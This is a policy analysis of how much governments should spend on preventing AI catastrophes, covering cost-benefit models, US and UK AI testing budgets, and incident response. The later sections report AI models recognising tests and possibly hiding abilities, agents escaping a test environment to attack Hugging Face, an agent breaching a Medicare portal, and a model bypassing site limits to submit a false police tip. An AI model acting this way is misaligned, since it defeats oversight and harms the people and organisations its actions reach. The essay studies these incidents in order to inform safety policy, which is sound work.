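The March 2025 draft of the model seems to mix units, counting the consumption that people give up over ten years as if it were one year's but valuing the lives saved in single years. With all ten years of cost included, the first dollar spent at the baseline would return about 40 cents, and the best policy would be to spend nothing. More hopeful assumptions would still justify spending. If the risk were 2%, half of it could be removed, and spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of that half, the first dollar would return nearly $2. The same correction cuts the quick estimate from 1.8% to about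 0.18% of GDP a year, or some $50 billion for the United States. Jones still writes in the abstract of the published chapter that most scenarios justify at least 1%.

The quick estimate gives $50 billion and the full model gives zero because they make different assumptions about how well spending works. Both put the same value on a life. Effectiveness is therefore the most important disagreement for setting a budget, and a break-even figure is more useful here than a recommended share of GDP. At $10 million a life, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion, so spending $1 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 3.3 million. That reduction seems easy to achieve, but an agency could spend $1 billion on unsuccessful research and not achieve it.

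### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Some philosophers, known as longtermists, argue for preventing catastrophes mainly because extinction would prevent an enormous number of future people from ever living. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think a democracy can't base its policy on this argument. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would vote it out. They argue that the tests agencies already apply to road safety and pollution rules would justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations counted for nothing.

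They begin with published estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next hundred years: a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Combined and spread evenly over time, these give a 1.85% chance per decade of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within the next ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

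Next they propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade, including vaccine development, a network to look for new germs in wastewater, arms control and AI safety research. They assume that it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They price those lives at $7 million, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. Finally they assume that the government pays all the costs at the start and that the benefit comes only after ten years, discounted at 7% a year:

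$$\frac{\$1.27\text{ trillion}}{1.07^{10}} \approx \$646\text{ billion}$$

About $517 billion of this goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes the test even without counting benefits to future generations. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 points more realistic, which would put the benefit at more than five times the cost. Also using the department's central value of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate would put it at more than 20 times the cost.

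They chose cautious values for everything except the most important assumption, that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. To support it, they ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This restates the assumption more vividly, as they more or less admit when they say a full defence would take more room than they have. On their cautious values, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, or 1 in 1,600, so it would still be worth its cost if they had overestimated the reduction by a third, but not by a factor of three. With their central values, it would be worth its cost even then.

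The argument is stronger for pandemics than for AI. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so this would remove about a fifth of the observed risk. No similar record exists for AI disasters on that scale.

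AI also accounts for very little of the package's cost. The itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which about $300 billion is for pandemic measures and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. A favourable ratio for the whole package is therefore only weak evidence that the AI part is worthwhile. On the cautious values, spending $10 billion on AI would be justified if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Many people who work on AI risk would find a reduction of that size easy to believe, but the calculation gives a sceptic no reason to believe it.

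The proposal is at least modest. It would spend $40 billion a year, or about 0.14% of US GDP, which is close to Jones's corrected quick estimate and about a hundredth of his baseline result.

### When the benefits of AI count too

Shulman and Thornley ask only how much to pay for safety, while Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask whether to develop transformative AI at all. Transformative AI here means machines that do every economically valuable task better than people, and "p(doom)" is the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. They imagine a benevolent planner who can accept a chance of extinction in return for much faster economic growth, or refuse and keep the economy growing at 1.75% a year.

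They calculate p(doom) itself from four probabilities: that such AI arrives, that it takes control of important decisions, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that, if its goals start out right, it later goes wrong and resists correction. Setting all four at 50% gives 19%. Setting the first at 20% and the others at 10% gives 0.38%. These inputs are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show how people who disagree moderately about each step can reach totals about fifty times apart.

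Growiec and Prettner then look for the largest chance of immediate extinction the planner would accept if AI otherwise raised growth to 30% a year. With a 3% discount rate, the answer depends almost entirely on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer:

| θ | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
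| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When θ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, and no amount of wealth can make up for a serious chance of losing everything. At 1 or below there is no limit, so decades of 30% growth can outweigh almost any risk. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which fits most studies of how individuals behave. But those studies observed people's choices within ordinary ranges of income, and here θ has to describe how humanity would feel about being thousands of times richer. They acknowledge that this question is unexplored and ask readers to treat the results with caution.

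They also calculate what the planner would pay to make AI safe if nobody could stop its development. With θ at 1, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of all consumption every year forever. This is less extreme than it sounds, because it is a share of a very rich future. At 30% growth a year, compounded continuously as in their model, an economy multiplies eightfold in about seven years, so giving up seven-eighths of consumption is the same as waiting about seven years longer to reach the same level of consumption.

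Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety research is "colossal". They may be right, but their model doesn't establish it. They calculate how much it would be worth paying to remove the risk completely, but setting a budget also requires an estimate of how much risk the money would remove, which they don't provide. Similarly, a patient with an incurable disease might pay everything he owns for a cure, but his doctors couldn't use that to decide whether to hire another nurse.

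### Do prices for small risks apply to large ones?

The figure of $10 million a life comes from studies that, as Shulman and Thornley note, typically ask about changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000. Jones applies it to a risk of 1 in 100. A worker who would give up $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk may not have $100,000 to give up to avoid a 1 in 100 risk. As payments take up more of people's income, they will presumably pay less for each further reduction in risk. Jones partly allows for this, since in his model each further dollar of lost consumption hurts more than the last.

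This objection applies much less to Shulman and Thornley's calculation. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 1 in 18,000 a year, which is well within the range of risks that the wage studies cover.

The standard figure could also be too low. Wage studies measure what people will pay to avoid dying while everybody else lives on. Growiec and Prettner point out that humanity may have reason to fear extinction more than the same number of separate deaths, because after separate deaths the survivors can have children and rebuild. Wage studies don't measure how much more. The standard figure is a defensible starting point for deciding what to pay for a modest cut in risk, but a weak basis for committing a tenth of GDP.

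### Several catastrophes at once

An argument for spending 5% of GDP on AI safety could presumably be repeated for pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a government can't decide separately how much to spend on each threat.

In their simplest example, two disasters are certain to strike at a future date, and each would halve consumption. People would give up 40% of their consumption, now and later, to avert either one. They would give up only 60% to avert both, because the first sacrifice leaves them poorer and makes a second one hurt more. Suppose averting each disaster costs 35%. Both projects pass an ordinary test, since 40% is more than 35%. But once people have paid for the first, the second is worth only

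$$\frac{0.60-0.40}{1-0.40} \approx 33\%$$

of what they have left, which is less than its cost. They should avert one disaster and live with the other.

Martin and Pindyck then apply the method to seven real dangers, using numbers they describe as rough and largely illustrative. Considered separately, all seven are worth averting. With the lower of two assumptions about people's aversion to risk, the best policy is to avert five and accept earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With the higher one, it is to avert the climate catastrophe but accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. The figures are too uncertain to guide policy, but they show that a benefit-cost ratio above one isn't always enough to justify averting a danger.

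Their result applies to projects so large that paying for them changes how rich a country is. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) found that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10% or more of annual consumption. A government that accepted this figure and Jones's 15.8% for AI couldn't just add the two, and paying similar shares to avert a few more catastrophes would exhaust the economy. This problem barely arises for a package costing 0.14% of GDP, and not at all for a single laboratory, so officials can judge spending of that size by comparing its costs with its benefits.

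### What one testing team is worth

Most decisions about AI safety evaluation concern sums far below 1% of GDP, and the harm in question needn't be extinction. The numbers in this example are invented. A government team tests one company's new model before release. There is a 1% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw, one that would cause $10 billion of harm if the company released it unchanged. If the flaw is there, the team has a 50% chance of finding it. If the team finds it, there is a 40% chance that the finding changes a decision, so that the company repairs the model or holds it back. The expected benefit of the test is

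$$0.01 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 \times \$10\text{ billion} = \$20\text{ million}$$

If the test costs $12 million, it is worth doing, although 998 times in 1,000 it will avert nothing.

Because the four numbers are multiplied together, a low value for any of them makes the test worth much less. If the company can ignore the team, and the chance that a finding changes anything drops from 40% to 5%, the test is worth $2.5 million. If nobody ever acts on the findings, it is worth nothing, however skilled the testers are. Somebody needs a reason to act, but it need not be a legal duty, since a company might act voluntarily because it fears lawsuits or bad publicity.

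Raising the chance of action from 40% to 80% would add $20 million. Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 100% would add the same amount, but no testing team could achieve that, whatever its budget. A minister with a little more money might therefore do better to spend it on securing the power to delay a release than on hiring more testers.

A second team is worth less than the first. If it works independently and also has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, the two teams together will find it 75% of the time, for a combined benefit of $30 million. The second team adds only $10 million of that and costs $12 million, so it isn't worth hiring, even though the pair's combined benefit exceeds their $24 million cost. If it uses the same methods as the first, it will miss the same flaws and add almost nothing. The company's own testing also reduces the value of the government's test. If the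 company's testers would have caught half of what the government team finds, the government's test would be worth $10 million, less than it costs.

False alarms reduce the value too. If the team wrongly reports a flaw in 5% of sound models, the company acts on 40% of those reports, and each needless delay costs $100 million, the benefit falls by about $2 million. A clean result could also do harm if it made the company careless about monitoring the model after release, but the formula doesn't include that harm.

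Officials could measure some of these numbers at moderate cost by planting known flaws in a model, counting how many the team finds, and recording which findings lead to a change. The 1% chance is much harder to measure, because a run of clean models, like a run of years without a flood, is weak evidence about the true chance. Yet the test is worth $20 million if that chance is 1% and only $2 million if it is 0.1%.

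## What does AI safety evaluation cost, and what do governments spend on it?

In the invented example, a government team spent $12 million on testing one company's model. The US government's real testing team, part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has about $10 million a year. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Members of both parties say it needs more money, but how much more depends on what a test costs.

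### What testers pay for

Some evaluations are cheap. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of AI agents, or less than $2 a run. The runs covered nine standard sets of tasks, such as writing code and navigating websites.

Looking for dangerous behaviour can cost far more, because the behaviour may be rare. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of runs, the chance that testers see it at least once in *n* runs is

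$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, evaluators need roughly 3/*p* runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. They need about 300 runs if the model misbehaves once in 100, and about 3,000 if it misbehaves once in 1,000. Suppose an agent spends hours in each run trying to break into a practice network, at a hypothetical $100 per run. Testing 50 scenarios would then cost $1.5 million for the one-in-100 fault and $15 million for the one-in-1,000 fault. Even the rarer fault would matter in a model that millions of people use.

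Someone also has to work out what happened in each run. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who led the leaderboard study, gives the example that testers used to check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, but it could have made a huge mistake on the way. To find that mistake, skilled people have to go through every step, or have another AI model do it and then check its judgement.

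Experts in AI testing are expensive. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that they could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The White House's 2027 budget request asks for an extra $16.053 million for the centre and 34 new AI posts, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing for that hearing. That comes to roughly $470,000 a post, though some of the posts may be outside the centre. The figure is well above a normal federal salary, presumably because much of the money is for computing, contractors and overheads.

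Staff who do this work increasingly rely on AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day. That is $600,000 over 250 working days, so $10 million would cover AI use for about 17 such researchers, with nothing left for their salaries. This figure probably overstates what a government tester needs, because OpenAI valued the usage at list prices, which it doesn't pay for its own models, and its researchers do many things besides testing. But a testing team that can afford only a small fraction of that amount will have trouble examining models as thoroughly as the people who build them.

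Some tests also need secrecy. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text of a bill that would establish the centre in law, provides for classified evaluations of risks such as chemical, biological and nuclear threats. That work requires staff with security clearances and computers cut off from the internet. A company that lends an unreleased model will also want it protected against theft. A team needs most of these things whether it tests two models a year or twenty.

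The rest of the cost recurs with every release. If *F* is the yearly cost of building tests and keeping secure facilities, *n* the number of models, *s* the staff cost of testing each one and *c* the computing, the total is

$$C = F + n(s + c)$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose the fixed annual cost *F* is $3 million, and testing each model takes eight people six weeks, at a cost of $300,000, plus $400,000 of computing. Testing ten models a year then costs $10 million, and testing twenty costs $17 million. The companies decide how many models to release, so if releases double from ten to twenty, a team whose budget stays at $10 million has to skip half the models or test all of them less thoroughly.

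### Three years at $10 million

FedScoop reports that the US centre received $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026. Congress made no new decision in 2025 because a full-year continuing resolution funded the Commerce Department.

For 2026, Congress did give NIST spending instructions, in the statement accompanying the law. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement, which directs "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and provides "up to $10,000,000" for work through the centre. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could give the centre $3 million, spend the other $52 million on different AI research, and still follow the instructions.

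In July 2024 the centre also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which mostly pays for upgrading government computer systems, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). The fund's managers argued that agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them, and that a shared testing centre would save the government billions of dollars. The loan raised the centre's funding by half for two years, and the centre got it partly by promising savings on ordinary government business, which are easier to put in a budget than the benefit of preventing a catastrophe.

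MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that the fund has required agencies to repay at least half of any new investment since February 2024. If that rule applied to the centre's loan, awarded five months later, the centre will have to repay at least $5 million, equal to half a year's appropriation, and gained at most $5 million overall.

The White House asked for a large increase for 2027. The House committee's briefing puts the new total at $27 million, while *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts it at $28 million. NIST's AI request rises by $17 million, of which $0.947 million adjusts the existing budget and $16.053 million is new money for the centre. Adding both to $10 million gives $27 million. Gates and Szakal seem to have counted the adjustment twice, by adding the full $17 million to a base of $11 million that already included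 it.

The administration proposed to more than double the centre's budget in the same request that would cut NIST as a whole by 54%. Most of that cut comes from dropping $663 million of one-off projects that members of Congress had requested. Without those projects, the cut to NIST's own work is about 28%. The request would take $28 million from quantum research and $19 million from biotechnology.

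| Fiscal year | Basis | Amount for the US centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Appropriation | $10 million |
| 2025 | Full-year continuing resolution | $10 million |
| 2026 | Appropriation | Up to $10 million |
| 2027, to 11 December 2026 | Continuing resolution | Yearly rate of up to $10 million |
| 2027, White House request | Not yet law | $27 million or $28 million |
| 2027 to 2032, H.R. 9363 | Proposed authorisation only | $20 million a year |

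The table leaves out the loan, which Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* spreads over two years at $5 million each.

### The bill and the $100 million amendment

In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for H.R. 9363, a bill by California Republican Jay Obernolte that would authorise $20 million a year. During the same session, according to the committee, members added standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models work, and an assessment of AI that does AI research by itself. They added no money for these duties. The mask stockpile ran into trouble in much the same way, because Congress added duties faster than it added funds.

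Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and wanted $100 million. He offered an amendment for the larger sum and then withdrew it, according to the committee's record and FedScoop. His stated reason, in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), was that nobody could yet know exactly how much money the centre needed. Transformer reports that a procedural rule stopped the larger sum before anyone formally introduced an amendment, but the committee's record contradicts this.

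Transformer may still be right that a bill can't authorise more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. It puts the current ceiling at $20 million, exactly the sum in the bill. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, supported a higher figure but said his committee should avoid undermining the bill's progress. So Obernolte may have withdrawn his amendment for a procedural reason as well as the one he gave.

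His stated reason is fair. In July he estimated that the centre would need close to $100 million a year "when the dust settles". That is a guess about the total, and it doesn't show what each extra $10 million would achieve. At the invented costs above, $100 million would pay for testing 138 models a year. A real centre would instead spend much of the money on harder tests, more secure facilities and research, but Congress could not judge the figure until someone set out those plans.

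H.R. 9363 would only authorise funding, and it would lapse five years after enactment. If it were enacted in December 2026, it would expire about ten weeks into fiscal 2032, the last year for which it specifies an amount.

Fiscal 2027 began in October without a budget, so the centre is running on the continuing resolution that expires on 11 December. At $10 million a year, the centre can spend about $2 million in those ten weeks, compared with $5.3 million at the rate the White House requested. If Congress extends the resolution to 31 March, as the White House budget office wants, and makes no exception for the centre, the gap will grow to about $8.5 million. A late increase would also be hard to use well, because the centre would have only six months to recruit the new staff and spend the money.

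### The UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute had £66 million in 2025/26 and is due to get £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025). The four-year total of £240 million comes from the 2025 spending review, which set aside £2 billion for the government's AI action plan (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*). Safety and security testing therefore gets 12% of the £2 billion, and most of the rest is for promoting AI.

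The Associated Press reports that the UK institute has eight times as much money as the US centre, while Transformer reports almost six times as much. The two reports use different American totals and seem to use different British years. The Associated Press counts $10 million for the US centre, and a British budget of £60 million, about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound, would be eight times that. Transformer also counts $5 million of the loan, which brings the American total to $15 million. The British budget of £66 million for 2025/26, about $88 million, would be 5.9 times that.

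The $15 million figure is the better measure of what the centre could spend this year, but $10 million better reflects what Congress has committed, because the centre must repay at least part of the loan. With either figure, the gap between British and American spending is much larger relative to national income. The British economy is about an eighth the size of the American one, so an eightfold difference in spending means Britain devotes roughly 60 times as large a share of its income to its institute.

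The British institute also has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer, which implies up to twice as much money per employee. DSIT doesn't break down the spending, but the extra money could pay for more computing or outside researchers.

The institute's budget is more secure than the US centre's because it is planned several years ahead, but it isn't growing. DSIT describes the £60 million a year as enough "to maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2% a year, the 2029/30 budget will buy about a sixth less than the 2025/26 budget did, while DSIT's research budget as a whole grows faster than inflation. Of the nine organisations and programmes in DSIT's table, only the institute and Britain's contribution to EU programmes get less cash in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The department also says it may move money between programmes and put less into those that aren't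 delivering, so the institute isn't guaranteed the full amount.

A flat budget would be reasonable if the number of models and the difficulty of evaluating them stayed the same. If either grows, a budget for "current operations" will cover a shrinking share of the work.

### The EU and Canada

The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest AI models, pays outside contractors for some testing. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, covering dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and loss of control over models. That figure excludes the office's own staff and other spending, so it can't be compared directly with the American or British totals.

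Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for a new AI safety institute, or about US$7 million a year. By that comparison, the US centre's budget isn't unusually small, and Britain's is very large. But the US centre has a reason to spend more than Canada's, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in the United States. This gives a US body more models to examine before release and a better chance of getting early access to them.

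### Is the centre poor because its work is invisible?

If the visibility effect were at work, the centre would lose money to projects that voters can see. For 2026, for example, Congress added $663 million to NIST's accounts for one-off projects that members had requested for organisations in their states and districts. This was 66 times the centre's maximum. Members can show voters a new laboratory at the local university more easily than a report that an AI model seems safe. Still, Congress would probably not have given the centre that money if it had dropped the projects.

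Voters' difficulty in seeing the results of AI tests can't alone explain why the American government spends so little on them. Most British voters can't see the results any more easily, yet their government spends far more.

Simple neglect is also hard to reconcile with how much support the centre has:

- Republican and Democratic senators introduced a bill in February 2026 to put the centre into law, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. A Senate committee had approved an earlier version in 2024.
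- In April, 26 organisations asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and the centre, in a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories included a software industry association as well as AI safety groups.
- Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said she would have voted for Obernolte's $100 million.
- Kratsios said the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". At the same hearing, Obernolte cited an OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, as a reason to provide them.

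Votes and statements like these are weaker evidence than they look, because authorising $20 million doesn't reduce any other programme's funding. Appropriators must fund the centre from a fixed total, and so far they haven't raised its share. The White House request is better evidence, because it proposed more money for the centre while proposing large cuts elsewhere.

### Turmoil in 2026

The centre struggled to keep a director in 2026, though this may not explain its small budget. In April, the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November, the Associated Press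 reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and that the head of NIST was also its acting director.

The centre's work became less public in the same period. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for security testing before release. Within a week the department had removed the announcement from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. Its staff continued testing models internally.

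All of this happened after Congress passed the last budget covering the centre, in January 2026, so it can't explain why the centre's funding stayed at $10 million for three years. It could easily affect the next budget, though, because appropriators may hesitate to more than double the funding of a body that has no permanent leader and publishes nothing.

The halt also deliberately made the centre's work less visible. The White House's April request had included about $5 million for research on advanced models and publishing evaluations of them, but two months later the same administration stopped the publishing. Keeping some findings secret can be justified, since a detailed report on how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. But a summary of which models the centre tested and what their developers changed could be safe to publish, and without one neither voters nor Congress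 can tell what the money achieves.

### A dispute about who should test models

The executive order also raised doubts about the centre's purpose. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for assessing advanced models. Some officials complained that the centre was already doing this work. By November the centre's officials were reporting informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others thought the connection could bring the centre more money.

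If the security agencies are taking over part of the testing, the US government spends more on it than the centre's budget. The gap between US and British spending would then be smaller than it appears, but if the agencies keep their spending secret, nobody outside government can say by how much. Companies are also hiring outside auditors, which makes the centre's role even less clear.

### Pay limits and lack of authority

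More money helps only if the centre can use it to hire the right people. H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Department hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay scales, with a maximum salary equal to the vice president's, roughly $290,000. At that maximum, all 15 salaries would total about $4.4 million a year. With $20 million, and especially with $100 million, the centre could fill these posts and still have most of its money left. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew that too, saying the right number wasn't yet clear.

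The centre also has little power to make anyone act on its findings, because no company or agency is legally required to follow its advice. Transformer reports that the centre was only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls in June on Anthropic's most advanced models. H.R. 9363 would leave testing voluntary, make publication optional and give the centre's director no regulatory power. It would also bar governments from regulating a company using information the company shares with the centre. As the invented example showed, a finding has no value if it changes no decision, so a finance official could reasonably ask for the centre to have more authority before approving more money for it.

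The UK institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but its work seems to have had some effect. OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none from the US centre, though the centre may have reported its findings privately. Transformer may also be biased, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, pays for a good deal of AI safety work. Still, the UK institute's record suggests that companies will listen to a well-staffed tester without a legal duty to do so, at least when it finds faults they want to fix. They may be less willing to act on a finding that would delay a profitable release.

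Inertia is the most likely main reason the budget stayed flat. Congress carried the first year's amount forward into 2025 and 2026. Low visibility may help explain why no powerful politician fought to change the amount during those years. By mid-2026 several were trying to change it, and the 2027 appropriation will show whether they support it enough to take money from something else.

### When models recognise the test

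*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) describes how AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Good behaviour in a test is therefore becoming weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, which weakens the case for any testing budget, however well spent. The test in the invented example cost $12 million and was worth $20 million, given a 50% chance of finding a dangerous flaw. If the model's awareness of the test cut that chance to 20%, the test would be worth $8 million, which is less than it cost.

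A model's suspicion that it is being tested mainly makes reassuring results less reliable. If the model misbehaves anyway, that is strong evidence of a problem. Tests of dangerous abilities are also affected less than tests of conduct, because a model that writes a working attack on a practice network can clearly do so, whether or not it suspects a test. But a model could deliberately hide an ability, so a low score is less reliable than a high one.

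Testers can respond by making their scenarios harder to tell from real work, examining what happens inside a model as well as what it does, and checking its behaviour after release. There is a stronger case for funding these methods than for running more of the old tests, but they need further research and more skilled labour for each model. The UK institute would have to pay for them from a budget meant to maintain its current operations, and the US centre from a budget that hasn't risen since 2024.

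## Who responds to a serious AI incident, and who pays for the capacity?

Testing doesn't catch every fault, so some AI models will cause trouble after passing their tests, and some will cause trouble during testing. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and an Anthropic model sent police a false tip about a murder. None of these incidents did much lasting damage, but in two of them the affected organisation heard nothing for more than eleven weeks. Somebody would probably have noticed a more destructive agent sooner, but nobody had made arrangements to ensure this.

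### What has to exist beforehand

Responding to an incident involves eight steps. "Reporting" here means telling whoever is supposed to respond, and "notification" means telling the people affected. "Triage" means deciding how serious the incident is and who should handle it.

| Step | What must exist beforehand | What responders can hire or buy during the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Records of what agents do, and monitoring that somebody checks | People to search old records |
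| Reporting | A known contact, with someone on duty | Very little |
| Triage | On-call staff who can wake up their superiors | Specialists to confirm a flaw |
| Containment | A tested way to cut off a model or server, and authority to use it | Engineers to close the hole permanently |
| Notification | Contact lists and deadlines | Lawyers and call-centre staff |
| Investigation | Preserved records and a right to see them | Outside investigators |
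| Recovery | Backups | Contractors and new equipment |
| Changes to rules | An official who has to answer recommendations | Expert panels and inquiries |

Only the items in the middle column need funding in a year without a serious incident. Recovery is often the most expensive step, but a government can pay for most of it afterwards, as it does after a flood. Detection has to be paid for in advance, because a company that kept no record of what its agents did in June can't create one in September, however much it spends.

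Cybersecurity firms sell retainers, under which a client pays a yearly fee and the firm promises to send a team within hours of an incident. A retainer costs less than a standing team, but the firm may struggle to keep its promise if many clients need a team in the same week.

Some preparation costs almost nothing, such as arranging in advance for incident responders to use AI models with fewer restrictions. When the software host Hugging Face was investigating the attack on its systems, its staff tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The Record reports that the models' safety filters blocked part of the work because it involved real attack code. Hugging Face instead used open-source models that it ran itself. OpenAI later gave it access to models with fewer restrictions, which would have been more useful a month earlier.

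### Where the time went

Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It accessed aggregate figures and internal file names that weren't public, but no patient records. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails released to the Australian parliament. The company told the government on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

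The Philadelphia incident began on 18 July, when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a tip it had invented. Police say Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told them on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

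The attack on Hugging Face was more serious. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, and hundreds of agents got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates the main part of the attack to 8 July and its peak to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own, and it said so publicly the next day.

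| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June | 18 July | 8–13 July |
| Developer finds out | By 12 August | 28 September | 20 July |
| Developer tells those affected | 10 September | 7 October | By 21 July |
| Days from incident to discovery | Up to 54 | 72 | 7, from the end of the peak |
| Days from discovery to notice | At least 29 | 9 | At most 1 |

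Most of the delay in Philadelphia, and probably in Australia, came before the developer knew about the incident. The companies therefore mainly lacked the capacity to detect incidents internally. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from test environments. The company conceded that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response.

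OpenAI's first public account was more flattering. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, though it credited Hugging Face with having already stopped the activity on its own systems. According to the later timeline, the internal alert came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

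The Australian government also lost some time. OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in what Information Age calls a daily sweep of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on the fifth day after the email, following a weekend. The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute were told on the ninth day.

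Services Australia already had a security operations centre staffed around the clock, so it needed a rule for forwarding urgent messages more than it needed another team. Its failure to notice the breach in June is a better argument for spending. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine that failure (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). However, an agent that reads some files and leaves is much harder to spot than one that shuts down a hospital's computers.

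In Philadelphia, an ordinary spam filter caught the false tip before any detective saw it. The police still called the delay unacceptable, which was reasonable because the next false tip might get through. Anthropic shut down the automated test and later cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A company can contain an incident this way within minutes, but only after it learns of the incident.

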